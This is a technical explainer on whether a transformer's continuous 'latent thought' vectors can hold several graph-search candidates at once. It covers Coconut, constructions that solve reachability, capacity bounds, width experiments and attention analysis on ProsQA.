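# Can One Hidden Vector in a Transformer Hold Several Search Candidates at Once? Attention Analysis, Probes and Causal Tests

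## Continuous thoughts, graph search and the claim of superposition

In latent reasoning, a language model works through the intermediate steps of a problem as lists of numbers instead of words. In the more familiar chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out each step before it answers. Each written step commits the model to one choice, so if it is looking for a route and writes "go to B" when C was right, it must turn back. A list of several hundred numbers can represent more than one choice, and in December 2024 researchers at Meta suggested that a single list in their model was holding several branches of a search at once. Other researchers have since proved that a transformer can work this way, but they disagree about whether trained transformers do.

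### From words to vectors and back

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers processes the embeddings, and each layer computes a new list, called a hidden vector, for every position in the text. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of the experiments start from, a hidden vector has 768 entries.

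Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the inner product of i's query with the key of every position j up to and including i: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights that are positive and add up to one:

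weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. (Most models also divide the scores by a constant first.) The layer multiplies each position's value by its weight, sums the results, and adds the total to the vector at position i. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer begins. Transformers therefore blend vectors at every layer, so showing that a hidden vector is a mixture is not in itself a new finding.

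After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden vector h at the last position with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one token, either by sampling or by taking the most probable, and appends its embedding as the next input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the choice carries less than 16 bits, while h has 768 entries. Later positions can still get some of the remaining information by attending to what the model computed at earlier ones, but the new input represents only a single token. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists this bottleneck among the reasons researchers want to move more of the computation into hidden vectors.

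### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the word out of the loop. Their method is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model reads the question as usual, followed by a marker that switches it into latent mode. It computes its final hidden vector at that marker, and the program copies the vector straight into the next input position, where an embedding would normally go. The vector is now a continuous thought. The model runs again over the longer sequence, produces another final vector, and the program copies that one too. After a fixed number of rounds a second marker switches the model back to language, and it writes its answer. The whole difference from ordinary decoding fits in two lines:

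- ordinary decoding: next input = embedding of a token picked from softmax(W h)
- Coconut: next input = h

Here W is the output layer. The copying works because h and an embedding have the same number of entries, and a final normalisation step keeps the entries of h from growing too large.

GPT-2 was not pretrained on inputs like these, so Hao and colleagues introduced them in stages. The model first trains on full written solutions. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, with one thought per step on the logic tasks and two per step on school arithmetic. The logic solutions have at most six steps, so by stage 6 only the question, the thoughts and the answer remain. For example, if a solution states that Tom is a terpus, that a terpus is a brimpus and that a brimpus is a lempus, stage 1 replaces the first step with one thought, and the model still writes the other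 two.

The training loss counts only mistakes in the words after the thoughts, so the thoughts have no target of their own. Training changes them only through their effect on the prediction of those words, which it can compute because every operation in between is differentiable. Each training question comes with only one worked solution, so if the thoughts come to hold several alternatives, that is a by-product of learning to predict a single path.

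With its staged training curriculum, Coconut reached 97.0 percent accuracy on ProsQA, a test that requires search through a graph. When Hao and colleagues skipped the curriculum and trained directly on the last stage, accuracy fell to 76.1 percent, no better than the 76.7 percent of a model trained to answer without reasoning steps.

### Searching a graph

A directed graph is a set of nodes with one-way links, or edges, between them. The reachability problem names a start node and two candidate destinations, and the task is to say which of the two a path from the start can reach. Take six nodes, A to F, with these edges:

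A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, F → D

The question is whether E or F can be reached from A. The reachable set after a given number of steps contains every node that can be reached from A in at most that many steps. It is {A} at first, {A, B, C} after one step and {A, B, C, D, E} after two. The frontier contains only the nodes whose shortest distance from A equals the current number of steps, so it is {B, C} after one step and {D, E} after two. F is never reached because its only edge leads away from it, so the answer is E. The optimal nodes are the frontier nodes on the path to the answer, which are C after one step and E after two.

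This procedure, which extends every frontier node before going deeper, is breadth-first search. A solver that can hold only one node at a time must choose between B and C at the first step, with no information in the nodes themselves about which is better. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and must backtrack.

ProsQA puts the same problem into sentences about invented categories. One question from the dataset has 23 statements in scrambled order, such as "Every fompus is a yerpus" and "Davis is a shumpus", and ends with "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Each name or category is a node and each statement is an edge, so this example has 18 nodes and 23 edges. The search from Tom goes as follows.

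| Steps from Tom | Frontier | Optimal node | Size of reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | terpus | 3 |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | brimpus | 7 |
| 3 | yerpus, lempus | lempus | 9 |

Tom is a lempus. The paths to scrompus start from Alex and Davis, two other individuals in the question. The average ProsQA graph is a little larger than this one, with 23 nodes, 36 edges and a shortest path of 3.8 links.

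Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require planning and search. Models that write out their steps do badly on it; the chain-of-thought baseline scored 77.5 percent, where guessing would score 50. But the model only has to choose which of two categories, lempus or scrompus, connects to Tom, and it could just as well work backwards from those categories. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model searched forwards from Tom, let alone that it kept a whole frontier in one vector.

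### The claim

Hao and colleagues looked at the probabilities the model gave to different next categories after one or two continuous thoughts. They concluded that a continuous thought can encode several alternative next steps, which lets the model search breadth-first and drop the wrong branches later.

In May 2025, Zhu, Hao and colleagues made this suggestion precise in *Reasoning by Superposition*. They describe the continuous thought after c steps as an equal-weight sum of the embeddings of all nodes reachable from the start within c steps, and prove that a two-layer transformer with suitable weights can produce exactly these sums. Such a model solves reachability in about as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. The best known method for fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps needs a number of steps that grows with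 the square of the number of nodes, though Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning could do better.

Superposition is attractive because it makes each step easy. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on how training produces such sums, contrasts global planning with local search. A model that writes its steps can follow only one path at a time, so it must either work out the right path from the whole graph in advance or backtrack. A model that carries every open path only has to find the nodes one link further on, which is much easier to learn.

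Because a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them, Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on a subset of ProsQA. It solved nearly every question, and its attention patterns and hidden vectors resembled those in the construction. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps solved about 75 percent, and a twelve-layer one solved 83 percent. Zhu and colleagues' model differed from the original Coconut in two ways that make the task simpler. It was trained from scratch, with no earlier training on ordinary text, and every node was a single token in its vocabulary, whereas GPT-2 has to split "scrompus" into several tokens. Training from scratch may determine whether superposition appears. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared models trained from scratch, fine-tuned pretrained models, and pretrained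 models with no extra training, and found signs of superposition only in those trained from scratch.

### Two other things called superposition

Zhu and colleagues describe search superposition, or superposition for short, in which one vector encodes several search candidates at once and each can be recovered separately. The opposite is a committed state, a vector that encodes a single candidate.

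In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, "superposition" already had another meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) used it for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the network represents it as a direction in the space of hidden vectors. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. One of the paper's toy networks represented five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. When one feature is active, a readout for its neighbour picks up some of the signal, which is called interference. Networks can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

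Neither kind of superposition implies the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a definition that requires feature directions to overlap and a single decoder to still read each feature back to a stated accuracy. The construction of Zhu and colleagues does not meet the overlap requirement, because they assume that all token embeddings are exactly perpendicular. Their continuous thought can therefore hold nine nodes at once without any feature superposition. Conversely, a network can represent thousands of overlapping features in a small space and still have only one search node active on a given question, which is a committed state. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, also call the two mathematically distinct despite the shared name. The abundant evidence that language models represent overlapping features therefore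 has no direct bearing on whether a continuous thought holds several branches of a search.

The third meaning comes from physics. Zhu and colleagues compare continuous thoughts to quantum superposition states and written tokens to "collapsed" states, and they write that the answer token "measures" the thought. This is only an analogy, because a hidden vector is a list of numbers that can be copied and read any number of times without changing. Any information lost when a model writes a word is lost because the program passes on one token instead of the whole vector.

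### What a positive answer has to show

A trained model searches in superposition if, on a single input, one vector holds several candidates, each candidate can be recovered separately from that vector, and the model uses the candidates to reach its answer.

The words "on one input" matter because an average over many inputs can suggest superposition where there is none. Suppose that a model, given many graphs like the six-node example, commits to B on half of them and to C on the other half. The average would show equal support for B and C, although no single vector held both. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that superposition requires the vector to hold competing incorrect candidates at the same time as the correct one. A signal that grows stronger for the optimal node is therefore not enough to show superposition, since a committed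 state would produce the same signal.

Separate recovery is harder to define, and researchers disagree on a definition. Gu and Fu list three things that a superposition must not be. For the six-node graph after one step, this means that the vector must not match a single node, must have a positive inner product with each of A, B and C, and must have almost no inner product with D, E or F. These criteria are strict in that a vector that held B and C but had dropped A would fail, even though the search no longer needs A. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues require much less, only that the hidden vector encode a distribution over several candidate continuations. Ordinary uncertainty can meet this definition. Nearly every final hidden vector in a language model gives some probability to more than one next word, and a split of 60 to 40 between B and C could come from two stored nodes or from one uncertain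 guess. Even if a vector is a sum of several others, it may be impossible to recover them from it. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. When all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which none is active.

The model may not use a feature even if a decoder can read it from the vector. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength. They put the claim that a decoder can read the feature near the bottom. A much stronger claim is that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the route the explanation proposes. Aswal and colleagues argue that readable content and attention patterns cannot establish how a latent-reasoning model works unless researchers also run such interventions and test comparison models that lack the supposed mechanism.

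High accuracy is no substitute for either. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) points out that papers on latent-reasoning methods make claims about what a thought contains but mostly report how many answers were right. In the original Coconut experiments, Hao and colleagues also trained a version with the same staged curriculum but with a fixed, learned "pause" token in place of each continuous thought, so no hidden vector was fed back as input. It scored 96.6 percent on ProsQA, nearly the same as Coconut's 97.0.

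Testing whether the model uses a stored candidate requires changing the vector itself. In the six-node example, an experimenter could remove C's share from the first continuous thought, leave B's share alone, and see whether the model still answers E. If this changes the answer, and removing B's share or an equally large random component does not, the stored C contributed to the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may have found E directly from the question, or it may have a second route that it uses when the first one fails.

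## How one vector can store a set of nodes, and how many fit

An experimenter can remove C's share of a continuous thought only if that share is separate from the rest, as it is in the transformer that Zhu and colleagues built. They set every weight by hand instead of training the model, so a reader can follow the numbers from one thought to the next.

The model reads the graph in a fixed format. Each edge takes three tokens: its source node, its target node, and an end marker called the edge token. A question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker and the start node follow the edges, in that order. The six-node graph from earlier (A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, F → D, with E and F as the candidates) takes 21 tokens in this format, including one that opens the sequence. The thoughts come next and take one position each, and an answer marker comes last.

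Every vector in the model has four parts: a content block that holds the token's embedding, buffers 1 and 2, which are the same size as the content block and start out empty, and a part that encodes the token's position. All token embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the inner product of an embedding with itself is 1 and with any other embedding is 0.

### Layer 1 puts each edge in one place

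A search step has to find the edges that leave the nodes reached so far. An edge's source and target are at separate positions in the input, so the first layer copies both onto the edge token, with the source in buffer 1 and the target in buffer 2.

A layer runs several attention operations, or heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. To copy a source, a head must put nearly all its weight two positions back when the current token is an edge token, and copy nothing when it is any other token. Zhu and colleagues call their design for such a head an attention chooser. For a chosen token x and a chosen distance ℓ, the score that position i gives to position j is

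score(i, j) = η × [ p(i) · p(j+ℓ) + ξ × m(i) × p(1) · p(j) ]

Here p(i) is a list of sines and cosines that encodes position i, and η and ξ are large constants. The inner product of two position encodings is greatest when the positions are the same. The number m(i) is 0 if the token at position i is x, and at least 1 otherwise.

When x is the edge token and ℓ is 2, the second term vanishes at every edge token, and the first is greatest at j = i − 2, the position of the source. At any other token, the second term dominates and is greatest at j = 1, so the head puts its weight on the opening token. Softmax weights must add up to one even when the head has nothing to copy, but the value at the opening token is zero, so weight placed there adds nothing to the head's output.

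Layer 1 has five of these heads. Two copy the source and target onto each edge token, two copy the candidates onto the reasoning marker, and one copies the last thought onto the answer marker. The heads depend only on token type and relative distance, so the same weights work for graphs of different sizes, up to a maximum input length. Zhu and colleagues also give a version for rotary position embedding, another common way to encode positions.

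### Layer 2 takes one search step

In the second layer, the query at a thought's position is the thought's content, and the key at an edge token is the source in buffer 1, multiplied by a constant τ. Their inner product is positive if the thought contains the edge's source and zero otherwise. The value is the target in buffer 2. Each thought therefore attends to the edges that leave its stored nodes, and the layer adds the targets of those edges to the thought.

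With k stored nodes, a matching edge scores τ/√(3k). The 3 appears because an edge token now holds three embeddings and the model rescales its vector to length 1. Suppose τ is 30 and the thought holds A, B and C. Four edges match, each with a score of 10, and the other 18 positions score 0. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, each matching edge gets almost exactly a quarter of the attention, and the other 18 positions together get about 0.02 percent. The scores fall as the thought stores more nodes, so τ has to be large enough for the biggest graph the model will be given.

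A small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then cleans up the vector by taking its inner product with every token embedding and replacing each product with 1 if it reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is 1/(4n) for a graph of n nodes, or about 0.042 for six nodes. The model then rescales the vector to length 1. This table gives the inner product of each node's embedding with the vector at each stage, starting from the embedding of A, which serves as thought 0.

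| Node | Thought 0 | After attention | Thought 1 | After attention | Thought 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.447 |
| B | 0 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 0.722 | 0.447 |
| C | 0 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 0.722 | 0.447 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.447 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.447 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three stored nodes give inner products of 1/√3, or 0.577, and five give 1/√5, or 0.447. F, which the search never reaches, stays at zero. Zhu and colleagues prove by induction that the pattern holds for any graph. If V_c is the reachable set after c steps, |V_c| the number of nodes in it, and u_v the embedding of node v, then

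thought c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c

The MLP corrects the uneven weights that attention produces. After the second round of attention, B has five times the weight of D, because B was already in the thought and the edge from A added it again. Without correction, new nodes would start with much less weight than old ones, and the small amounts of attention on non-matching edges would leave traces of unreached nodes. The hard jump from 0 to 1 is an idealisation, since GPT-2 uses a smooth function there.

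The weights don't have to be equal. In their follow-up on training, Zhu and colleagues prove that if a thought has a positive weight on every reached node, the next thought does too. Each node keeps its old weight and gains μ times the weights of the nodes with an edge to it, where μ is a positive number that depends on training. In the six-node graph with μ = 1, the weights after two steps, before any rescaling, are 1 for A, 2 for B and C, and 1 for D and E. With μ = 3, they are 1 for A, 6 for B and C, and 9 for D and E, so the newest nodes have the largest weights. In both cases, the nodes with positive weight are exactly the reachable set.

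### The answer token compares the candidates

At the answer marker, layer 1 copies the last thought into buffer 1. Layer 2 then attends to the reasoning marker, which holds both candidates, and adds them to the content. The MLP sets every entry that passes its threshold to 1 and adds the buffer entries to the content entries. Each node therefore gets one point if it is a candidate and one point if it is in the thought.

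In the example, E gets 2 points, F gets 1 as a candidate, and A, B, C and D get 1 each as reached nodes. The answer marker also has 1 point, so the vector has length √10. Rescaling it to length 1 leaves E at 0.632 and everything else at 0.316, so the output layer picks E.

The comparison works only if exactly one candidate is in the stored set, which the task guarantees once the model has taken enough steps. After one thought, neither E nor F is in the set, so they tie. Extra thoughts don't change the answer because the reachable set stops growing, so thought 3 would be identical to thought 2. This leads to the main theorem of Zhu and colleagues, that a single two-layer transformer can solve reachability with the same weights for every graph up to a maximum size, if the number of thoughts is at least about the graph's diameter D.

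### Is it faster than writing?

On an average ProsQA graph, the best known written method takes n² = 529 steps, while the shortest path has about four links. Such bounds ignore constant factors, so these figures show only how the two methods scale.

To prove a strict separation, Zhu and colleagues would also need a lower bound showing that written reasoning cannot solve reachability in about D steps, and they do not have one.

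*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. The paper proves that, for reachability, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. The proof first fixes part of the input so that it absorbs every head's attention. Each hidden vector then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. If the written reasoning is short, fixing a few more symbols determines both the reasoning and the answer, even though most of the input can still vary. This is a contradiction if the problem's answer still depends on the part that can vary.

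Layer 2 in the construction above spreads its attention over four edges at once, which a hard-attention head cannot do. Written reasoning with ordinary attention might therefore need fewer steps than Amiri and colleagues require.

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove a more general result for ordinary attention. They treat a computation as a network of small operations, some of which need the results of others. A model that writes its steps can carry out one operation per step, so it needs about as many steps as there are operations. With continuous thoughts, a model can carry out all the operations that are ready at once, so it needs only as many thoughts as there are operations in the longest dependent chain.

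They compare both kinds of model with logic circuits to show that this difference does not just come from a poor choice of written method. The class TCᵏ contains the problems that circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth of about (log n)ᵏ, where n is the input length. With about (log n)ᵏ thoughts, a latent model can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a model with the same number of written steps can solve at most those in TCᵏ⁻¹. Most complexity theorists believe that these classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

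Reachability itself falls into the gap when k is 1. Circuits of logarithmic depth can solve it by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths they check, so a logarithmic number of thoughts is enough. Written reasoning needs more than a logarithmic number of steps, unless a standard conjecture about circuits is false. The number it needs could be anywhere from slightly more than log n to n².

Xu and Sato's result also depends on width, the number of entries in each hidden vector. They let width grow with the size of the problem, allow a different model for each input length, and compare width to the number of processors in a parallel computer. Latent reasoning takes fewer steps by doing more work in each one, and that work has to fit in the vector. For some problems, though, written reasoning that samples its tokens at random can estimate the number of solutions, while deterministic latent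 reasoning cannot.

### What the sum leaves out

In the construction, a continuous thought contains every node reached so far, with the start node as prominent as the newest ones. Nothing in thought 2 marks D and E as the frontier. Finding the frontier requires comparing thought 2 with thought 1 to see which nodes are new.

The model also repeats work because it has no record of which nodes it has already expanded. When it computes thought 2, half of its attention goes to A → B and A → C, although B and C are already in the thought. Trained models, by contrast, give frontier nodes more weight than older ones.

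The vector also doesn't store the paths. If the graph had the edges B → E and C → D instead of B → D and C → E, the reachable set after two steps would still be {A, B, C, D, E}, and thought 2 would be identical. The thought represents the set of nodes the search has reached, so picturing it as a collection of paths is misleading, even though Zhu and colleagues describe it as a "superposition of multiple valid search traces".

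Any plain sum of embeddings loses the order of its items. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the example that the sequence 2, 1, 7 has the same sum as 2, 7, 1. To keep the order, a representation has to bind each item to its role, such as its position. One way is to multiply every entry of the item's vector by every entry of its position's vector, which gives a table of numbers, and then add up the tables. A thought could store paths in the same way by binding each node to the node before it. With 23 perpendicular node vectors, such a table would have 23 × 23 = 529 entries, compared with 23 for the plain set.

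The omission doesn't affect reachability, because the answer depends only on whether a candidate is in the set. A reader can also still recover the path by combining the thoughts with the question. E first appears in thought 2, the only edge into E comes from C, and C first appears in thought 1 with an edge from A. But a probe looking for whole routes in a single thought should find nothing, even in a model that follows the construction perfectly.

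### When the embeddings overlap

Perpendicular embeddings take up one dimension each, so the content block and each of the two buffers need at least one entry per token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 40 tokens, that is 120 entries, plus those for position. GPT-2's vocabulary would need more than 150,000, while a hidden vector in GPT-2 small has 768.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a real model could fit the three blocks into a smaller shared space if their directions were almost perpendicular. Recovery would then no longer be exact, because the stored nodes would interfere with one another. This interference limits how many nodes a vector can hold.

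Random embeddings give a useful estimate. Let every token have a random direction in d dimensions, and let the thought be the sum of k of these embeddings divided by √k. The inner product of the thought with the embedding of a stored node w is

1/√k + (1/√k) × Σ u_v · u_w, summed over the other k − 1 stored nodes v

The first term is the signal, and the second is cross-talk from the other nodes. The inner product of two random directions averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size. Because these products have random signs, a sum of k − 1 of them is typically about √((k − 1)/d) in size, and dividing by √k leaves roughly 1/√d. A node that is not stored has no signal and about the same cross-talk.

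Cross-talk therefore hardly depends on k, the number of nodes the thought holds. Typical cross-talk is 0.036 at width d = 768 and 0.125 at d = 64. The signal shrinks as nodes are added, and the ratio of signal to cross-talk is √(d/k).

| Stored nodes | Signal | Signal ÷ cross-talk at width 768 | Signal ÷ cross-talk at width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
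| 9 | 0.333 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 23 | 0.209 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose a graph has 23 nodes, the thought holds nine of them, and a readout counts a node as stored if its inner product is more than half the expected signal. At width 64, the readout would get about two of the 23 nodes wrong in every thought. At width 768, it would make a mistake in about one thought in 30,000. If the content block had just a third of those 768 entries, it would make a mistake in about one thought in 13.

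Mistakes also spread, because the MLP in the construction gives every node that passes the threshold the same weight. If a node wrongly passes, the next step follows its edges too. In the six-node graph, a single false entry for F would make the two candidates tie.

Training can find directions that overlap less than random ones. The vectors for a vocabulary of 40 tokens can all be orthogonal in 64 dimensions, as long as the buffers don't need the same dimensions. A result about search engines gives a limit that applies to every arrangement of vectors. Many search engines represent documents and queries as vectors and return the k documents whose inner products with the query are largest. Reading nodes from a thought is the same kind of readout, with nodes in place of documents and the thought in place of the query.

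Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions such a system needs if some query must be able to pick out every possible set of k items from n. They require each chosen item to score higher than every other item by at least 2γ, with all vectors of length 1, and prove that

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k items. The proof is short. Take two different sets, with one item that is only in the first and another that is only in the second. The query for the first set must rank the one above the other by at least 2γ, and the query for the second set must do the opposite. This forces the two queries to lie at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around every query without any overlap. All the balls fit inside a single ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing the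 volumes gives the bound.

Any set of nodes can come up in graph search, because a question can link the start node directly to any others. For nine nodes out of 23, there are 817,190 possible sets. In this case the construction separates stored from unstored nodes by 0.333, so γ is one sixth and the bound is seven dimensions. For nine nodes out of 50,000, the bound is only 44. The hidden vectors of ordinary language models have far more dimensions than either bound.

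But this lower bound is loose. For pairs of items out of 100, with γ = 0.1, it gives a minimum of 4 dimensions. Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 when they used gradient descent to adjust the vectors directly, without a language model. A network that has to compute the sets as well as represent them may need many more.

### Width in trained models

In *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) varied the number of stored candidates and the width together. Their method, CoT2, feeds a soft token back into the model. This token is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's output probabilities. Unlike Coconut, CoT2 trains each intermediate step against an explicit target, so the experimenter decides how many candidates a vector should hold.

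In Gozeten and colleagues' main task, the model is given a few numbers and must find the smallest non-negative total it can make by putting a plus or a minus in front of each. For 2, 1 and 4 the answer is 1, from −2 − 1 + 4. After one number the running total is 2 or −2, and after two it is −3, −1, 1 or 3. Nothing at that stage shows which of these totals will lead to the answer. Gozeten and colleagues rank all complete sign choices by how close their final totals are to zero and keep the best B. They train the model to spread its probability at each step over the running totals that those B choices produce. When B is 1, the model trains on the correct path alone, as in written reasoning.

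They trained two-layer models from scratch on problems with four numbers, which have 16 possible sign choices. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Width | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.5 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 55.3 |
| 24 | 70.4 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| 32 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

With an embedding dimension of 16, tracking all 16 choices was no better than tracking one, and tracking half of them worked best. With a dimension of 24, tracking all of them worked best. Gozeten and colleagues conclude that the embedding dimension determines how many choices it is best to track in parallel. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task with soft tokens if the embedding dimension is large enough.

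The results also show that the embeddings don't need to be exactly perpendicular. After three numbers between 1 and 9, the running total can be anything from −27 to 27, and each of these 55 totals has its own embedding, so they cannot all be perpendicular in 24 dimensions. A single question has at most eight different running totals at that stage. If the embeddings were random, the signal with eight stored would be only about 1.7 times the cross-talk. The model still answered correctly 96.6 percent of the time, so training must have produced embeddings, or a way of reading them, that work despite the overlap.

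However, storage doesn't explain all of the benefit of width. Models that tracked a single path had no set of candidates to store, yet they improved from 55.5 to 84.9 percent between widths 16 and 32. Wider models are more capable in general. But the full set went from one of the worst choices at width 16 to the best at width 24, which suggests that storage also matters.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut itself on a version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. They trained models from scratch, varying width and depth while keeping each model at about 15 million parameters. The model with two layers of width 768 reached 96.0 percent, four layers of width 544 reached 91.8, eight of width 384 reached 81.6, and twelve of width 320 reached 72.4. They take this as evidence that success depends more on width than on depth.

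The comparison is weaker than it looks because the narrower models are also deeper. In the appendix, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report that twelve-layer models with the full width of 768 averaged 71.7 percent over three training runs, slightly below the narrow twelve-layer models. Eight-layer models scored 83.4 percent at full width and 81.6 percent at half width. The extra layers alone could therefore account for most of the decline. Deep models also vary a lot between runs, and a single twelve-layer run at full width, reported in the main text, reached 91.2 percent.

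The other experiments by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues are more convincing because they change the width and hold the depth fixed. The table shows accuracy in percent and how many points the model lost when they removed its continuous thoughts.

| Width | 2 layers | Loss without thoughts | 4 layers | Loss without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9 | 2.6 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| 128 | 67.1 | 6.5 | 61.3 | 0.9 |
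| 256 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 66.6 | 6.0 |
| 384 | 91.6 | 33.8 | 90.5 | 57.8 |
| 768 | 96.7 | 64.7 | 96.2 | 80.2 |

Adding layers did not make up for a lack of width. At width 64 or less, no model with two, four, eight or twelve layers scored above 68.3 percent. Removing the thoughts lowered their scores by at most 2.9 points, so these narrow models had evidently not learned to use the thoughts.

Models of both depths pass 90 percent somewhere between widths 256 and 384. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compare this with a theoretical minimum on the order of 28, the approximate number of nodes in a graph. That minimum covers only the content block. The construction also stores a source and a target at every edge token, bringing the total to 84 entries for 28 nodes, or 120 for the whole vocabulary of 40 tokens, plus some for position. A model of width 128 has barely that much room and still fails, and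 the observed threshold is two to three times that width.

One possible reason is that a transformer divides its width among its heads. In the construction, a single head in layer 2 compares the thought with the source of every edge, and it needs a separate dimension for each token to do this exactly. The models here split their width equally among eight heads, so each head has 32 dimensions at width 256 and 48 at width 384. Only the larger model's heads have enough dimensions for 40 tokens. This explanation is a guess based on the arithmetic, because several heads could share the nodes between them, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not vary the number of heads.

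The width threshold can vary for the same task. Gozeten and colleagues also trained Coconut from scratch on ProsQA, and their model answered 90.0 percent of questions correctly with four layers, four heads and a width of 32. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got 53.9 percent with four layers at the same width. The two groups encoded the graphs differently, and Gozeten and colleagues used only questions with five links, so the width a model needs seems to depend heavily on how it receives the graph and how it trains.

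## What attention patterns reveal about the nodes being explored

In Zhu and colleagues' construction, a thought that holds B and C attends to the edges leaving those nodes and to almost nothing else. If a trained model works the same way, an experimenter can infer which branches it is following from the edges each thought attends to. Zhu and colleagues tried this on the small model they trained on ProsQA.

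### The trained model

The model has two layers with eight attention heads each and a width of 768. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 14,785 ProsQA questions and tested it on 419, all with solutions of three or four links. The average solution has 3.5 links, so about half the questions need three and half need four.

At stage i of the curriculum, the model produces i continuous thoughts and must then output the i-th node on the path to the answer. For the question about Tom, it must output terpus after one thought and brimpus after two. Once the stage number exceeds the length of the solution, the model produces one thought per link and then answers.

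The trained model answered nearly every test question correctly. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps got about 75 percent, as did one that answered with no reasoning steps, so writing out the steps did not improve accuracy at this size. Since guessing would score 50 percent, a two-layer model can get halfway from guessing to a perfect score without intermediate steps, and only the improvement beyond 75 percent needs an explanation that involves the thoughts.

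The result depends on the training settings. In their follow-up on training, Zhu and colleagues started from a two-layer model that scored 98.8 percent and changed one setting at a time. Using four or twelve heads instead of eight made little difference. Accuracy fell to 62.0 percent with half the width, 62.1 with half the learning rate (the size of each training update), and 67.4 with twelve layers. Longer training restored some of the lost accuracy. With a longer first stage, the model with half the learning rate reached 97.0 percent, and a twelve-layer model with the same lower rate reached 99.6. The deep models of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues may have scored badly for the same reason.

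### Copying in the first layer

In the construction, the first layer copies each edge's source and target onto its edge token. In Zhu and colleagues' attention map from the trained model, edge tokens put nearly all their attention on their own source and target. Their follow-up shows the same pattern in the first layer of a four-layer model.

But a model that holds only one node at a time also needs this copying. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a two-layer transformer for depth-first search, which follows one path, writes down each node it visits and backtracks from dead ends. Its first layer also copies information from each token to the next, so that an edge's source and target end up in the same place. They prove that on densely connected graphs with N nodes, a single layer would need capacity (heads times width times bits of precision) that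 grows with the square of N, while two layers need only about N log N. We should therefore expect this kind of copying in any compact model that looks up edges, whether or not it searches in superposition.

### Which edges each thought attends to

The construction takes its search step in the second layer, so attention there is more informative. For each thought, Zhu and colleagues took the layer-2 attention weights at the position that produces it. They then summed the weights on each edge's three tokens (source, target and edge token) across all eight heads to get one number per edge.

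They then sorted the edges by source. An edge is reachable if its source is in the reachable set, and unreachable otherwise. Frontier edges are the reachable edges whose source is on the frontier, and the optimal edge is the frontier edge on the path to the answer. They averaged each group over the test set, separately for each step.

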